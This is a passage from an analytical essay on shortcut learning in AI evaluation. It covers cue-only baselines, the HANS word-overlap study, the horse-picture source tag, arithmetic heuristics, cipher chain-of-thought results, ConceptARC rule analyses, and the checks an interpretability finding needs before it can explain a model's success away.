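Niven and Kao's two experiments are examples of the two standard tests for a surface cue.

In a *cue-only baseline*, researchers train a model on a part of the input that shouldn't be enough to do the task. The best-known version comes from *natural language inference*, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) describes a simple classifier that treated text as a bag of words and word pairs and got many of the answers right without seeing the premises. *Dissecting vocabulary biases datasets through statistical testing and automated data augmentation* (2023) reports that a larger model scored 69% on SNLI, one of the main datasets, from the hypothesis alone and 88% with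 the premise as well. Guessing would give about 33%.

The cues come from how crowd workers wrote the data. They saw a premise and made up a hypothesis for each label. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks while talking to two men on a loading dock, the entailed sentence was the vaguer "There are at least three people on a loading dock". The neutral sentence added a motive, that she was selling the sticks to help provide for her family. A classifier can learn that vague sentences tend to be entailed and that those that add a motive tend to be neutral. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reports the hypothesis-only test for ten datasets and recommends that every new dataset come with one.

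A high cue-only score shows that the cue was available, but it doesn't show that the model used it when given the full input. A low score doesn't rule out other surface cues either. For instance, a classifier given only the hypothesis can't detect that the hypothesis repeats the premise's words.

In a *balanced dataset*, the cue points to the wrong answer as often as to the right one. A model that relies on the cue falls to chance, while a competent model should roughly keep its score. This test can show that a particular model lacks the ability. But designers can balance only the cues they know about, and the test can stop working once models train on the dataset. When Niven and Kao also trained BERT on mirrored items, its score rose above chance again, which they attribute to new statistical patterns in the combinations of claims and warrants.

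### Word overlap between sentences

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that inference models answered "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". "The actor was paid by the judge" contains the same words but does not entail that hypothesis.

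The training data favoured such a rule. Of the roughly 393,000 training pairs in MNLI, 2,158 have complete overlap and are entailed, while only 261 have complete overlap and are not entailed. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could handle them by learning a separate rule about negation and keeping the overlap rule.

McCoy and colleagues then built a dataset called HANS. It has 30 templates with 1,000 sentence pairs each, and every word of each hypothesis also appears in its premise. In half of the templates, the premise does not entail the hypothesis. They chose the vocabulary to keep every sentence plausible, and used only verbs that appear in the relevant constructions at least 50 times in MNLI. HANS also covers two narrower versions of the rule. In one, the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise, such as "The actor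 danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced". In the other, it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

BERT, trained on MNLI, scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS it scored as follows.

| What the hypothesis takes from the premise | Accuracy where the rule is right | Accuracy where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
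| All its words, in any order | 95% | 16% |
| An unbroken run of words | 99% | 4% |
| A complete grammatical unit | 98% | 16% |

In the last column, BERT got nearly all of the sentences wrong, in the direction the rule predicts. Three older models did worse still, with no score above 11%. These scores are more revealing than a fall to chance would have been, because a model that found the sentences confusing would guess and get about 50% right. Online workers got 76% of a sample right and linguists 97%, and the online workers did equally well whether or not the rule gave the right answer.

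These results explain away only a narrow part of BERT's success on MNLI, namely its correct "entailment" answers on pairs with complete overlap, which had looked like evidence that it followed sentence structure. The strict form of the rule can't account for BERT's 84% score, because such pairs make up only about 0.6% of MNLI's training set. A looser rule, under which a lot of overlap is enough, would cover more pairs, but HANS doesn't test it. And when McCoy and colleagues trained BERT not to use the rule, by adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to its training data, its MNLI score hardly changed (84.4% instead of 84.1%).

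BERT may still have been able to follow sentence structure. Although it scored 0% on pairs that only swap subject and object ("The doctor saw the lawyer", "The lawyer saw the doctor"), earlier work had found that the same model was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore think that BERT probably had the information but had not learned from MNLI to use it for inference.

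The retraining results fit this view. After retraining, BERT scored essentially 100% on every part of HANS. It might have memorised the templates, so McCoy and colleagues repeated the training with some templates held back. BERT then did well on some of the held-back templates, such as those with an adverb at the start, but got 0% on others, such as passive sentences that do entail the hypothesis. On a separate set of comparison sentences with overlapping words, retraining raised its accuracy on the pairs without entailment from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. BERT had therefore learned more than the templates, but it was still far from a general grasp of syntax.

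### The tag on the horse pictures

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, studied two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that works from statistics about small patches of an image. They were almost equally good at identifying pictures with horses, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

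Lapuschkin and colleagues used *layer-wise relevance propagation* to see which parts of a picture each classifier relied on. This method starts from the classifier's output score for "horse" and works backwards through the computation, dividing the score among the pixels to produce a heatmap. For the neural network, the most relevant pixels were on the horse and its rider. For the Fisher vector classifier, they were in the bottom left corner, on a small tag giving the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag like this, and nobody had noticed for almost a decade.

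The heatmaps suggested a cause, and Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed it by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse, while the neural network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse". This test was equivalent to Pfungst stooping in front of Hans without asking a question.

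The classifier missed the horse in the edited picture even though it was still in plain view, so the experiment both undercut the original success and showed an inability. But a tag on a fifth of the pictures can't produce an average precision of 80.5%. Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted the heatmaps automatically into groups and found four strategies. Two used the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. A third used hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding, and the fourth used the horse and rider. So the tag completely explains away the success on some pictures, but the classifier had at least some ability to detect horses on others. Lapuschkin and colleagues still expected it to do badly outside the benchmark, which seems right given how much it depended on surroundings. It recognised boats mainly by the water, and it classified a shipwreck on dry land as an aeroplane.

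The neural network did well in the horse comparison, but it also relied on a shortcut when recognising aeroplanes. It needs square images, so the experimenters had padded the pictures by repeating the pixels at their edges. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. The horse comparison therefore gave little evidence about how the network recognised aeroplanes.

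### Why a verdict stays with one model and one test

Later studies support the findings about BERT. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT with standard training on MNLI scored 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% on the HANS pairs where word overlap is misleading. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that its baseline models, also trained for the task, labelled 94.7% of HANS pairs "entailment", when only 50% are.

But the extent of BERT's failure varies between training runs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies on MNLI. The copies started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting values of the final classifier. They all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but between 0% and 66% on the pairs that swap subject and object. Someone who trained only one copy could have judged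 BERT's grasp of syntax quite differently depending on which copy they happened to get. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the copies as falling into two groups that differ internally, one that follows the overlap rule and one that generalises better.

The conclusion that BERT learned nothing about argument comprehension doesn't seem to extend to RoBERTa, which has the same design but was trained on far more text. *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested both models without training them on the task, by inserting each warrant into the argument and checking which version the model assigned a higher probability. On the mirrored items, the larger version of BERT scored 51.7% and RoBERTa scored 59.9%, still far below the human score of 90.9%. On the original items,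 BERT scored only 47.7% by this method, which suggests that it could exploit the cues only after being trained on the dataset.

Newer models mostly answer from a prompt, with a few worked examples or none, so they have less chance to learn one dataset's quirks. Their failures are also harder to interpret. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama and Mistral models with up to 405 billion parameters on HANS and four other inference datasets. The models did poorly on HANS with no examples in the prompt, but a single example improved their accuracy considerably, and the gains levelled off at around ten. The improvement from one example suggests that much of the initial failure came from not knowing what the task was. The paper also found almost no HANS text in the training data it checked, so memorised questions are unlikely to explain the improvement.

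*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026) reports a test of current models that resembles a cue-only baseline. It measures how much of their above-chance performance models keep after researchers delete every noun from the sentences. On MNLI, RoBERTa trained for the task keeps 72%, GPT-4o 56%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49% and Mistral Large 3 36%. On ANLI, a dataset designed to defeat models, all four keep between 23% and 26%. The newer models thus seem to depend less than RoBERTa on the words that remain in MNLI, but the four models barely differ on ANLI. These percentages don't measure shortcuts alone, because a good reader could also work out some answers from the remaining words.

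Recent evidence on the argument task is more limited. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) includes it among five tests of reasoning about arguments, on which GPT-4.1 averages 0.56 out of 1. That average also covers tasks such as sorting fallacies into 13 types, so it doesn't show how well GPT-4.1 chooses warrants. The items come from the original dataset rather than the mirrored one, so a high score on them would still need checking for surface cues.

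Shortcuts in image models also vary with how the models were trained. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) compares which features lead several models to rate two pictures of garbage trucks as similar. CLIP, which learned by matching images to text, relied on a written logo in the corner, while SimCLR and BarlowTwins, which learned from images alone, relied on the truck.

Verdicts don't transfer between models because failure on the balanced version of a test is evidence only about the model that failed. BERT scored 50% on the mirrored items, but each new model has to be tested on them separately. The original argument task still contains the word cues, so they remain a reason to distrust any new model's score on it, especially if the model trained on those items. A new test needs its own checks.

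Having language models write the questions doesn't remove this need. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers that see only the hypothesis also do well on inference data written by language models. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models tend to do better on metaphor questions when the two sentences share more of their wording, and suggests that this overlap may explain their high scores. That evidence is only a correlation, and a set of metaphor questions balanced for word overlap would be a better test.

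## Partial explaining away: when shortcuts account for only some of a success

The Fisher vector classifier relied on a tag to find some horses, and on hurdles or the horses themselves to find others. In many discoveries of shortcuts, the model does use the shortcut, but the shortcut can't produce the whole score. Subtracting the score that the shortcut can reach and attributing the rest to competence doesn't work, for reasons an invented example shows.

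### Why subtracting the scores fails

Suppose a test has 100 questions with two answer choices each, so guessing scores 50%. In 40 of the questions, some word gives the answer away. A simple rule that follows this cue and guesses on the rest gets those 40 right, plus half of the other 60, for a score of 70%. A model scores 90%. If we subtracted the rule's score from the model's, we would attribute 20 of the model's 40 points above chance to the cue and the other 20 to competence.

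But the 70% is the rule's score, and the model may never have used the cue. If it didn't, all 40 points above chance came from competence. If it did, it got all 40 cued questions right and 50 of the other 60. Allowing for lucky guesses, it must have worked out 40 of those 60 and guessed half of the remaining 20 correctly. It could probably have worked out about two thirds of the cued questions too, so without any cues it would score about 83%, or 33 points above chance. The cue alone would add 20 points to chance. These contributions add up to 53 points rather than 40 because on about 27 of the cued questions, either the cue or the model's competence would have been enough.

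| How the model reaches 90% | Cued questions | Uncued questions | Cued questions with the cue removed | Whole test using competence alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It never uses the cue | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| It uses the cue, and its competence works equally well everywhere | 100% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| It uses the cue, and its competence works only on uncued questions | 100% | 83% | 50% | 70% |
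| It uses the cue and a second, undiscovered shortcut | 100% | 83% | 50% to 100% | 50% |

Subtraction gives the right answer only in the third row, where the competence fails on exactly the questions that contain the cue. This could happen if the cue appeared only in the hardest questions, but there is usually no reason to expect that.

Researchers can tell some of these cases apart by scoring the uncued questions separately. A model that used the cue and otherwise guessed would get 50 or more of the 60 uncued questions right about once in 12 million attempts, so a score of 83% on them shows that the model has some other way of answering. Removing the cue from the other 40 questions separates the second row from the third, but neither test can rule out a second shortcut.

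A mechanism's *coverage* is the share of the behaviour, across inputs, that it accounts for. "Accounts for" can mean more than one thing. In the second row, the cue is enough to produce 40 of the 90 right answers, or 44%. But if the cue were removed, the model would lose only about 7 of them, because it would still get the rest of the 40 right through competence or luck.

### Arithmetic from many small rules

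The same problem comes up when researchers disable a mechanism inside a model. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They tested two sizes of Llama 3 and two older models, Pythia and GPT-J, using numbers small enough for the model to read each as a single chunk of text. To find the parts that mattered, they ran one prompt through the model, swapped in activations from a different prompt, and measured how much the answer shifted. They then kept those parts, which together form a circuit, and replaced everything else with average values. On their measure, the circuit retained 96% of the full model's performance.

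Within the circuit, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to promote the right answer. (A neuron here is a single value in a layer's computation.) Most of them responded to a narrow numerical pattern. One became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and made answers in that range more likely. Others responded when the first number was even. Several such rules together can favour 158 over every other number, though none can do so alone. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to rules of this kind and called the collection a "bag of heuristics".

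The 96% is a score for the whole circuit, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy these rules explain. A circuit that used the method children learn at school could score just as high. The score also comes only from sums the model got right, and it measures how strongly the circuit favours the right answer, which is only a stand-in for accuracy.

Disabling the rules gives better evidence. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the sums that the rule applied to fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%. A sum like 226 − 68 falls under several types at once, so the drop can't be treated as one type's separate share of the successes. Four such drops would add up to more than the original 95 points. In a second experiment, they switched off neurons from all the rules that applied to a particular sum. In Pythia, switching off 25 of these per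 layer brought accuracy close to zero. The model therefore depends on the rules together for almost all its correct answers, but it can lose any one type and still get most sums right.

If researchers had found only the rule for results between 150 and 180, they would have correctly identified a shallow mechanism but learned very little about how the model does the rest of its subtraction.

A model may be able to use algorithms as well as the whole collection of heuristics. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) lists the evidence for both in language models. The evidence for algorithms includes components that pass carries from one column to the next in a model with seven billion parameters. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) tests which simple rules best predict how models compare quantities, but allows that a model may also contain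 exact computation.

Column addition depends on carries, so they are a good place to look for an algorithm. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, points out that most earlier studies of arithmetic inside language models used no problems with carries. Dalton tested Olmo-3, an open model, on sums of up to six digits, and probes could read the carries from its activations. Dalton then tried to flip a carry in 64 pairs of problems where this should change exactly one digit of the answer. In the fully trained model, the more successful of two methods produced the predicted answer in 12.5% of pairs, and the other never did. The model may still use an algorithm, since Dalton may have intervened in the wrong places. Dalton also leaves open the possibility that heuristics work alongside one.

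Longer sums can test whether a model has a general procedure for addition, because rules fitted to short numbers should fail on them. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that a small Llama model's accuracy collapsed on longer numbers even after training had improved its internal representation of the digits. This is evidence against the model having a general procedure. But a model that has the procedure could still fail the test if it cannot represent longer numerals.

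### Three influences on one cipher

In *chain-of-thought* prompting, a model writes out intermediate steps before giving its answer. This often improves accuracy, which looks like evidence of reasoning. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) used shift ciphers to try to separate reasoning from other causes of success. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so a shift of 3 turns CAT into FDW.

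This task lets experimenters vary difficulty, familiarity and the type of answer independently. The size of the shift sets the difficulty. A shift of 13 is by far the most common online, where people use it to hide spoilers, so familiarity doesn't simply follow difficulty. The answer can be anything from an ordinary word such as "shrines" to a nonsense string such as "xcbrouw".

Prabhakar and colleagues worked out what scores different methods would produce. A model that applied the rule exactly would always score 100%, while one that made occasional slips would do worse as the number of steps grew. Its score might rise again for very large shifts, since moving back 25 places in the alphabet is the same as moving forward one. Memorisation would produce a spike in accuracy at a shift of 13, and a bias towards likely text would produce higher scores on ordinary words.

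GPT-4 showed the last three patterns together, and Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B showed similar ones. GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts without written steps and averaged 32% with them. In a regression, answer probability, how common the shift was, and the number of steps each had a clear effect when the other factors were held constant. The regression doesn't show how much of the 32% each factor accounts for.

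A comparison of GPT-4's written letters with its final answers shows how they interact. Each row covers 100 words.

| Shift and type of answer | Letters right, answer right | Letters wrong, answer right | Letters right, answer wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, likely | 19 | 34 | 7 | 40 |
| 4, unlikely | 7 | 1 | 14 | 78 |
| 13, likely | 15 | 55 | 1 | 29 |
| 13, unlikely | 7 | 19 | 9 | 65 |

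With a shift of 13 and likely words, GPT-4 got 70 answers right, but in 55 of those cases its written steps contained at least one wrong letter, so the steps can't fully explain that score. With a shift of 4 and unlikely strings, it got every letter right in its steps 21 times but then gave a wrong final answer in 14 of those cases, so the final score of 8% understates how often the steps worked. The bias towards likely text thus raised the score in the first set and lowered it in the second. Subtracting the shortcut's contribution from the score doesn't work here, because that method is valid only if shortcuts never lower scores.

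Memorisation seems to have given GPT-4 a separate way to reach the right answer. On unlikely strings, it recovered from wrong letters 19 times with a shift of 13, but only once with a shift of 4. A preference for real words can't explain that difference, since the strings were nonsense. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 could also go straight from the coded text to the answer when the shift was 13, which was familiar to it.

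They call what remains "noisy reasoning". GPT-4's nearly perfect performance on an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters supports this description, because it shows that the model could do the underlying calculation. The decline with larger shifts is weaker evidence, because a model would show the same decline if it had a simple rule for moving one letter along and could repeat it only a few times before going wrong.

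Later models still show some of these influences. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran the cipher task on o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason in steps. Its accuracy ranged from 47% on the least likely answers to 92% on the most likely. It did about equally well on shifts of 12 and 13 when the answers were likely, but better on 13 when they were unlikely. A test with only likely answers could therefore have hidden the contribution of memorisation.

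Chen, Huang and Chen's *Strategy-Induct* (2026) reports a score of 98.4% for OpenAI's o3-mini across all 25 shifts, which leaves almost no room for a higher score at a shift of 13. But the test used only the most likely words, so it can't show whether answer probability still affects the model's score. The same model scored only 24.6% with a different prompt, largely because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so that score alone would badly understate the model's ability.

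### Right answers and stated rules

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, an essay from July 2026, cites work at the Santa Fe Institute as showing that reasoning models can beat carefully designed puzzle benchmarks by using shortcuts. The study, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), found that shortcuts accounted for only some of the successes. It tested three models on the 480 puzzles of ConceptARC. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver must apply the same change to a new grid. The puzzles use simple ideas such as "inside" or "above", and in the text version the digits 0 to 9 stand for colours.

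Beger and colleagues asked models for the rule as well as the finished grid. They judged whether each rule captured the designers' intended idea, fitted the examples in an unintended way, or didn't fit them. In one puzzle, the right rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the digit for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule worked on the examples but gave the wrong final grid.

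The table shows results for the text version, except that people worked from pictures. The last three columns divide up the correct grids.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended or wrong rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 27.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 27.6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 18.6% | 1.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 7.3% | 18.8% |

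Most of the models' successes thus came with the intended rule. Multiplying the first two columns shows that o3 gave both the right grid and the intended rule on about 55% of the puzzles. For people, the figure is between 54% and 68%, depending on how many of the unclassifiable rules are counted as intended. People were slightly less accurate, but they probably grasped the intended ideas better.

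The 27% doesn't directly measure fragile success, because "unintended" covers rules of very different quality. Some depend on accidents, such as which colour has the highest digit. But Gemini decided which cells lay outside a shape by checking whether they touched an area connected to the grid's border, which is close to a definition of "outside". Beger and colleagues don't count unintended rules as errors.

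The classification also assumes that the stated rule is the one the model used. The rule and the grid agreed in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked. This supports the assumption, but several rules can produce the same grid, so agreement doesn't show which one the model used. When they ran 48 of the puzzles three times, each model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases. The overall proportions stayed stable, but a model that used a shortcut on one run might have given the intended rule on the next.

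To see how much one cue mattered, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits in two benchmarks with symbols such as "?" and "&". GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from an average of 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1, and from 23% to 15% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. They take this as a sign of overfitting to the digits. Some of the loss may instead come from the unfamiliar format, but either way the model kept most of its accuracy on ARC-AGI-1.

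When the puzzles were shown as pictures instead of text, accuracy understated how well the models understood them. o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29%, and for Gemini the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put objects slightly out of place.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, tests the rules on more grids per puzzle, using 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the individual grids, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. An unintended rule that happens to work on one grid will often fail on another, so requiring all ten to be right exposes some lucky successes. But a model can also fail this stricter test through a single slip in copying a grid. If every grid had an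 independent 63.5% chance of success, a model would get all ten right only about 1% of the time. The real figure is much higher, which suggests that models find dependable rules for some puzzles and not for others.

Mondorf and colleagues also found that the models' internal representations grouped puzzles by operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, more than by the benchmark's concepts, such as "inside and outside". The models had therefore learned something general, though not quite what the benchmark's designers intended. All the models studied have publicly available weights, and the results may not carry over to the strongest commercial models.

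### Principled circuits alongside shallow rules

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that models normally mix principled methods with shortcuts. Training does little to limit how many ways of doing a task a model can learn, and the model tends to run many of them at once. Some are principled, meaning that one compact procedure gives right answers for a whole class of inputs. Others are memorised fragments or rules of thumb. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, for example, one route estimates the total at roughly 92 while another computes its last digit, 5.

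Their clearest case of a principled circuit comes from a 2023 experiment by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda and his colleagues, who trained a small network on addition that wraps around like a clock, but with 113 hours instead of 12. The network soon memorised its training examples but failed on new ones. Much later, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. It had learned to treat numbers as angles and add them by rotation.

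Nanda's team disabled the rotation circuit, and separately disabled everything else, so that they could measure the circuit and the memorised answers throughout training. The circuit formed while the memorised answers were still there, and before accuracy on new sums peaked. Anyone who found the memorised answers at that stage would have been wrong to conclude that the network could only memorise.

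Which route a model relies on can also depend on the input. Othello-GPT, a small model trained on transcripts of the board game Othello, tracks the board internally and uses this to choose legal moves. Near the end of a game it seems to rely less on its internal board, and researchers suspect that it switches to simpler rules. A shortcut found in late positions would therefore be a poor guide to how the model plays earlier.

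Shallow mechanisms can also hide a principled one. Beckmann and Queloz cite studies of syllogisms that found a circuit for logical form and other mechanisms that respond to how plausible the content is. These other mechanisms can outweigh the circuit, so a model may reject a valid argument because it contains an absurd premise such as "All vegetations are institutions". Such failures show that the model's logic can't always be relied on, but they don't show that the model lacks it.

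Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even broad success can't show whether a model used principled mechanisms or many heuristics. That is too strong when applied to any particular heuristic, because a well-designed test can rule it out. In the invented example, the cue can't explain success on questions that don't contain it. But a model with thousands of small rules may have others that cover the new questions too. Backup mechanisms, which take over when researchers disable the main one, make it even harder to find every way the model can reach an answer.

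Confirming one shortcut weakens the evidence for competence only on the questions where that shortcut could have worked. For the remaining questions, we have to estimate again how likely it is that the model succeeded through competence rather than a second, undiscovered shortcut.

Finding one shortcut can still make success on the remaining questions weaker evidence of competence, because a second shortcut may now seem more likely. A test that accidentally revealed some answers may well have revealed others. If a thorough search finds no second shortcut, success on the remaining questions becomes stronger evidence again.

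## What an interpretability finding must establish before it explains behaviour away

In the noisy-OR example with strengths of 0.9, a pass puts the probability of competence at 0.57, and confirming the shortcut lowers it to 0.32. That drop takes the shortcut for granted. In practice, researchers have to find a shallow mechanism and then show that it produced the passes. Their case rests on seven assumptions, and a finding can satisfy some of them while failing others. (The mechanism must also be a true rival to the competence, rather than the means by which the model exercises it.)

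### The mechanism is not an artefact of the method

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis on the scan. The analysis found places in the salmon's brain that significantly predicted the emotional situations. Some places matched by chance because the analysis tested a great many without correcting for the number of tests.

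Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, got a similar result from BERT. They replaced all its trained weights with random numbers, so the network kept nothing it had learned, and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the main patterns in its activations correlated significantly with whether a sentence was positive or negative. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment of new sentences better than chance.

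Unlike the salmon's brain, which held no information about the photographs, the random network probably did hold information about the sentences. Even random weights turn different words into different numbers, and a probe can learn which numbers go with "terrible". The probe's success is then real, but it isn't evidence of what BERT learned in training.

In the probability calculation, this assumption determines how confident we can be that the shortcut exists. Suppose a method gives a positive result for 95% of the models that have the shortcut. If it also gives one for 5% of the models that lack it, a positive result lowers the probability of competence from 0.57 to 0.34. If that false positive rate is 80%, the probability falls only to 0.54, so the finding is very weak evidence against competence.

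The natural test is to run the same method on networks that can't contain the mechanism. Méloux and colleagues trained probes on the real network and on 20 copies with fresh random weights, then calculated

p = (1 + number of random copies that do at least as well) / (number of random copies + 1)

With 20 random copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a finding misses the usual threshold of 0.05 if even one copy matches the real network.

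Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than chance, but no layer passed this test. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. In a third experiment, probes on a small Pythia model predicted the locations of places from their names. The random copies kept the trained word representations this time, but the real model's final layers still did better. So some findings pass this control, but not all. The test is also weak with so few copies, and the sentiment result doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, since its advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers.

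Researchers can also shuffle the labels and retrain the probe, but this only tests whether the activations carry any information about the labels, and a randomised BERT might well pass.

### The account is the right one among those that fit

Researchers can identify a real component of a model and still describe it wrongly. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a model that translates English into Spanish, where "doctor" must be masculine or feminine. In its training text, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. Researchers find a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form. It might respond to doctors, which would make the model biased, or to men, which would be innocent. Both descriptions fit the training text, so researchers need to test the neuron on sentences about women who are doctors or men who aren't.

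Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many accounts can fit a single behaviour. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and 85 circuits gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed.

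They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. A network can compute XOR in more than one way. It could check for "A or B, but not both", or for "A without B, or B without A", and the intermediate steps differ. Each circuit allowed 536 consistent readings on average, for a total of more than 45,000.

They also worked in the opposite direction, taking two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that could carry out the steps of each. A match counted as perfect if changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect as changing the corresponding neurons. They found 159 perfect matches in all, with at least one for each algorithm.

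The problem got worse in larger networks, where the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. These are toy networks, and nobody has done a similar count for a large language model. But in a bigger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

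Having several accounts that fit matters for explaining away only when they disagree about competence. All 45,000 readings of the XOR network give the right answer for every pair of inputs, so the network can compute XOR whichever reading is correct. Two different circuits for the word-overlap rule would equally undermine BERT's inference score as evidence of competence. But when some of the accounts are shallow and others are principled, the probability of the shortcut is only the shallow accounts' share. If that share is 70%, the probability of competence in the worked example is 0.49 instead of 0.32.

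Researchers can test competing accounts by finding inputs or interventions for which the accounts predict different results. This is better than choosing the simplest circuit, since the right account may involve one more neuron than the wrong one. Repeating the analysis with different random seeds, settings and paraphrases also helps, because an account that changes with the random seed is unlikely to be the right one. Barez and colleagues call this check stability.

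### The model uses the mechanism

BERT probably had information about subjects and objects that it didn't use for inference, and a model can likewise have the information needed for a shortcut without using it. For example, a probe might detect word overlap, or the format of a test question, in a model whose answers depend on neither.

This assumption concerns the strength of the shortcut. An idle shortcut has a strength of zero, so it is equivalent to no shortcut. In the worked example, the correct probability of competence would then be 0.89, the figure for a model without the shortcut. Anyone who treated the probe's result as confirmation of the shortcut would instead say 0.32, and few other mistakes in the calculation change the answer as much.

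Testing whether a model uses a pattern in its activations takes an intervention, but some interventions don't establish use. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss steering, in which researchers add a chosen pattern to a model's activations. If this makes the model refuse requests, the researchers have found a way to control refusal, but they haven't shown that the model relies on the pattern when it refuses without steering. Copying activations from one run to another can have a similar problem, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which such changes activated alternative pathways.

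Evidence is therefore more convincing when researchers disable the suspected mechanism as well as stimulate it. Barez and colleagues recommend two controls. One is to disable randomly chosen components of the same total size, to see how much damage any disturbance of that size would do. The other is to check unrelated behaviours, since an intervention that breaks the whole model will also break the behaviour under study.

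### The mechanism is enough to produce the behaviour

A mechanism that the model uses may still contribute little to its passing the test, so the calculation requires the probability that a model with the shortcut but without the competence would pass. Confirming a shortcut with a strength of 0.2 would leave the probability of competence at 0.62, compared with 0.32 for a strength of 0.9.

Researchers often report that changing a component shifted a model's output, and call the component sufficient. It was sufficient to shift the output, which is a much weaker claim than being sufficient to produce the right answer. Barez and colleagues define a score for the stronger claim. They replace the activations of everything outside the mechanism with reference values, such as averages, and calculate

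sufficiency = performance with only the mechanism active / performance of the whole model

A circuit's sufficiency, its score divided by the whole model's, can be misleading when guessing can succeed. On a test with two answer choices, a circuit that only guesses scores 50%. If the whole model scores 90%, the circuit's sufficiency is 56%, although it does nothing useful. Comparing the circuit with random circuits of the same size exposes the problem, because they would score about the same.

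Experimenters can also add the cue where it doesn't belong, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag from the horse pictures. A cue-only baseline is less direct evidence, because the model under study may not use the cue.

### The mechanism covers the inputs that counted as evidence

The calculation treats the pass that persuaded people as a single event, E, but a shortcut may work on only some of the questions. Suppose a model passes both halves of a test and the shortcut works only in the first half. In the worked example, the probability of competence is then 0.89 after the shortcut is confirmed, because passing the second half is almost as strong evidence of competence as passing a separate test without the cue.

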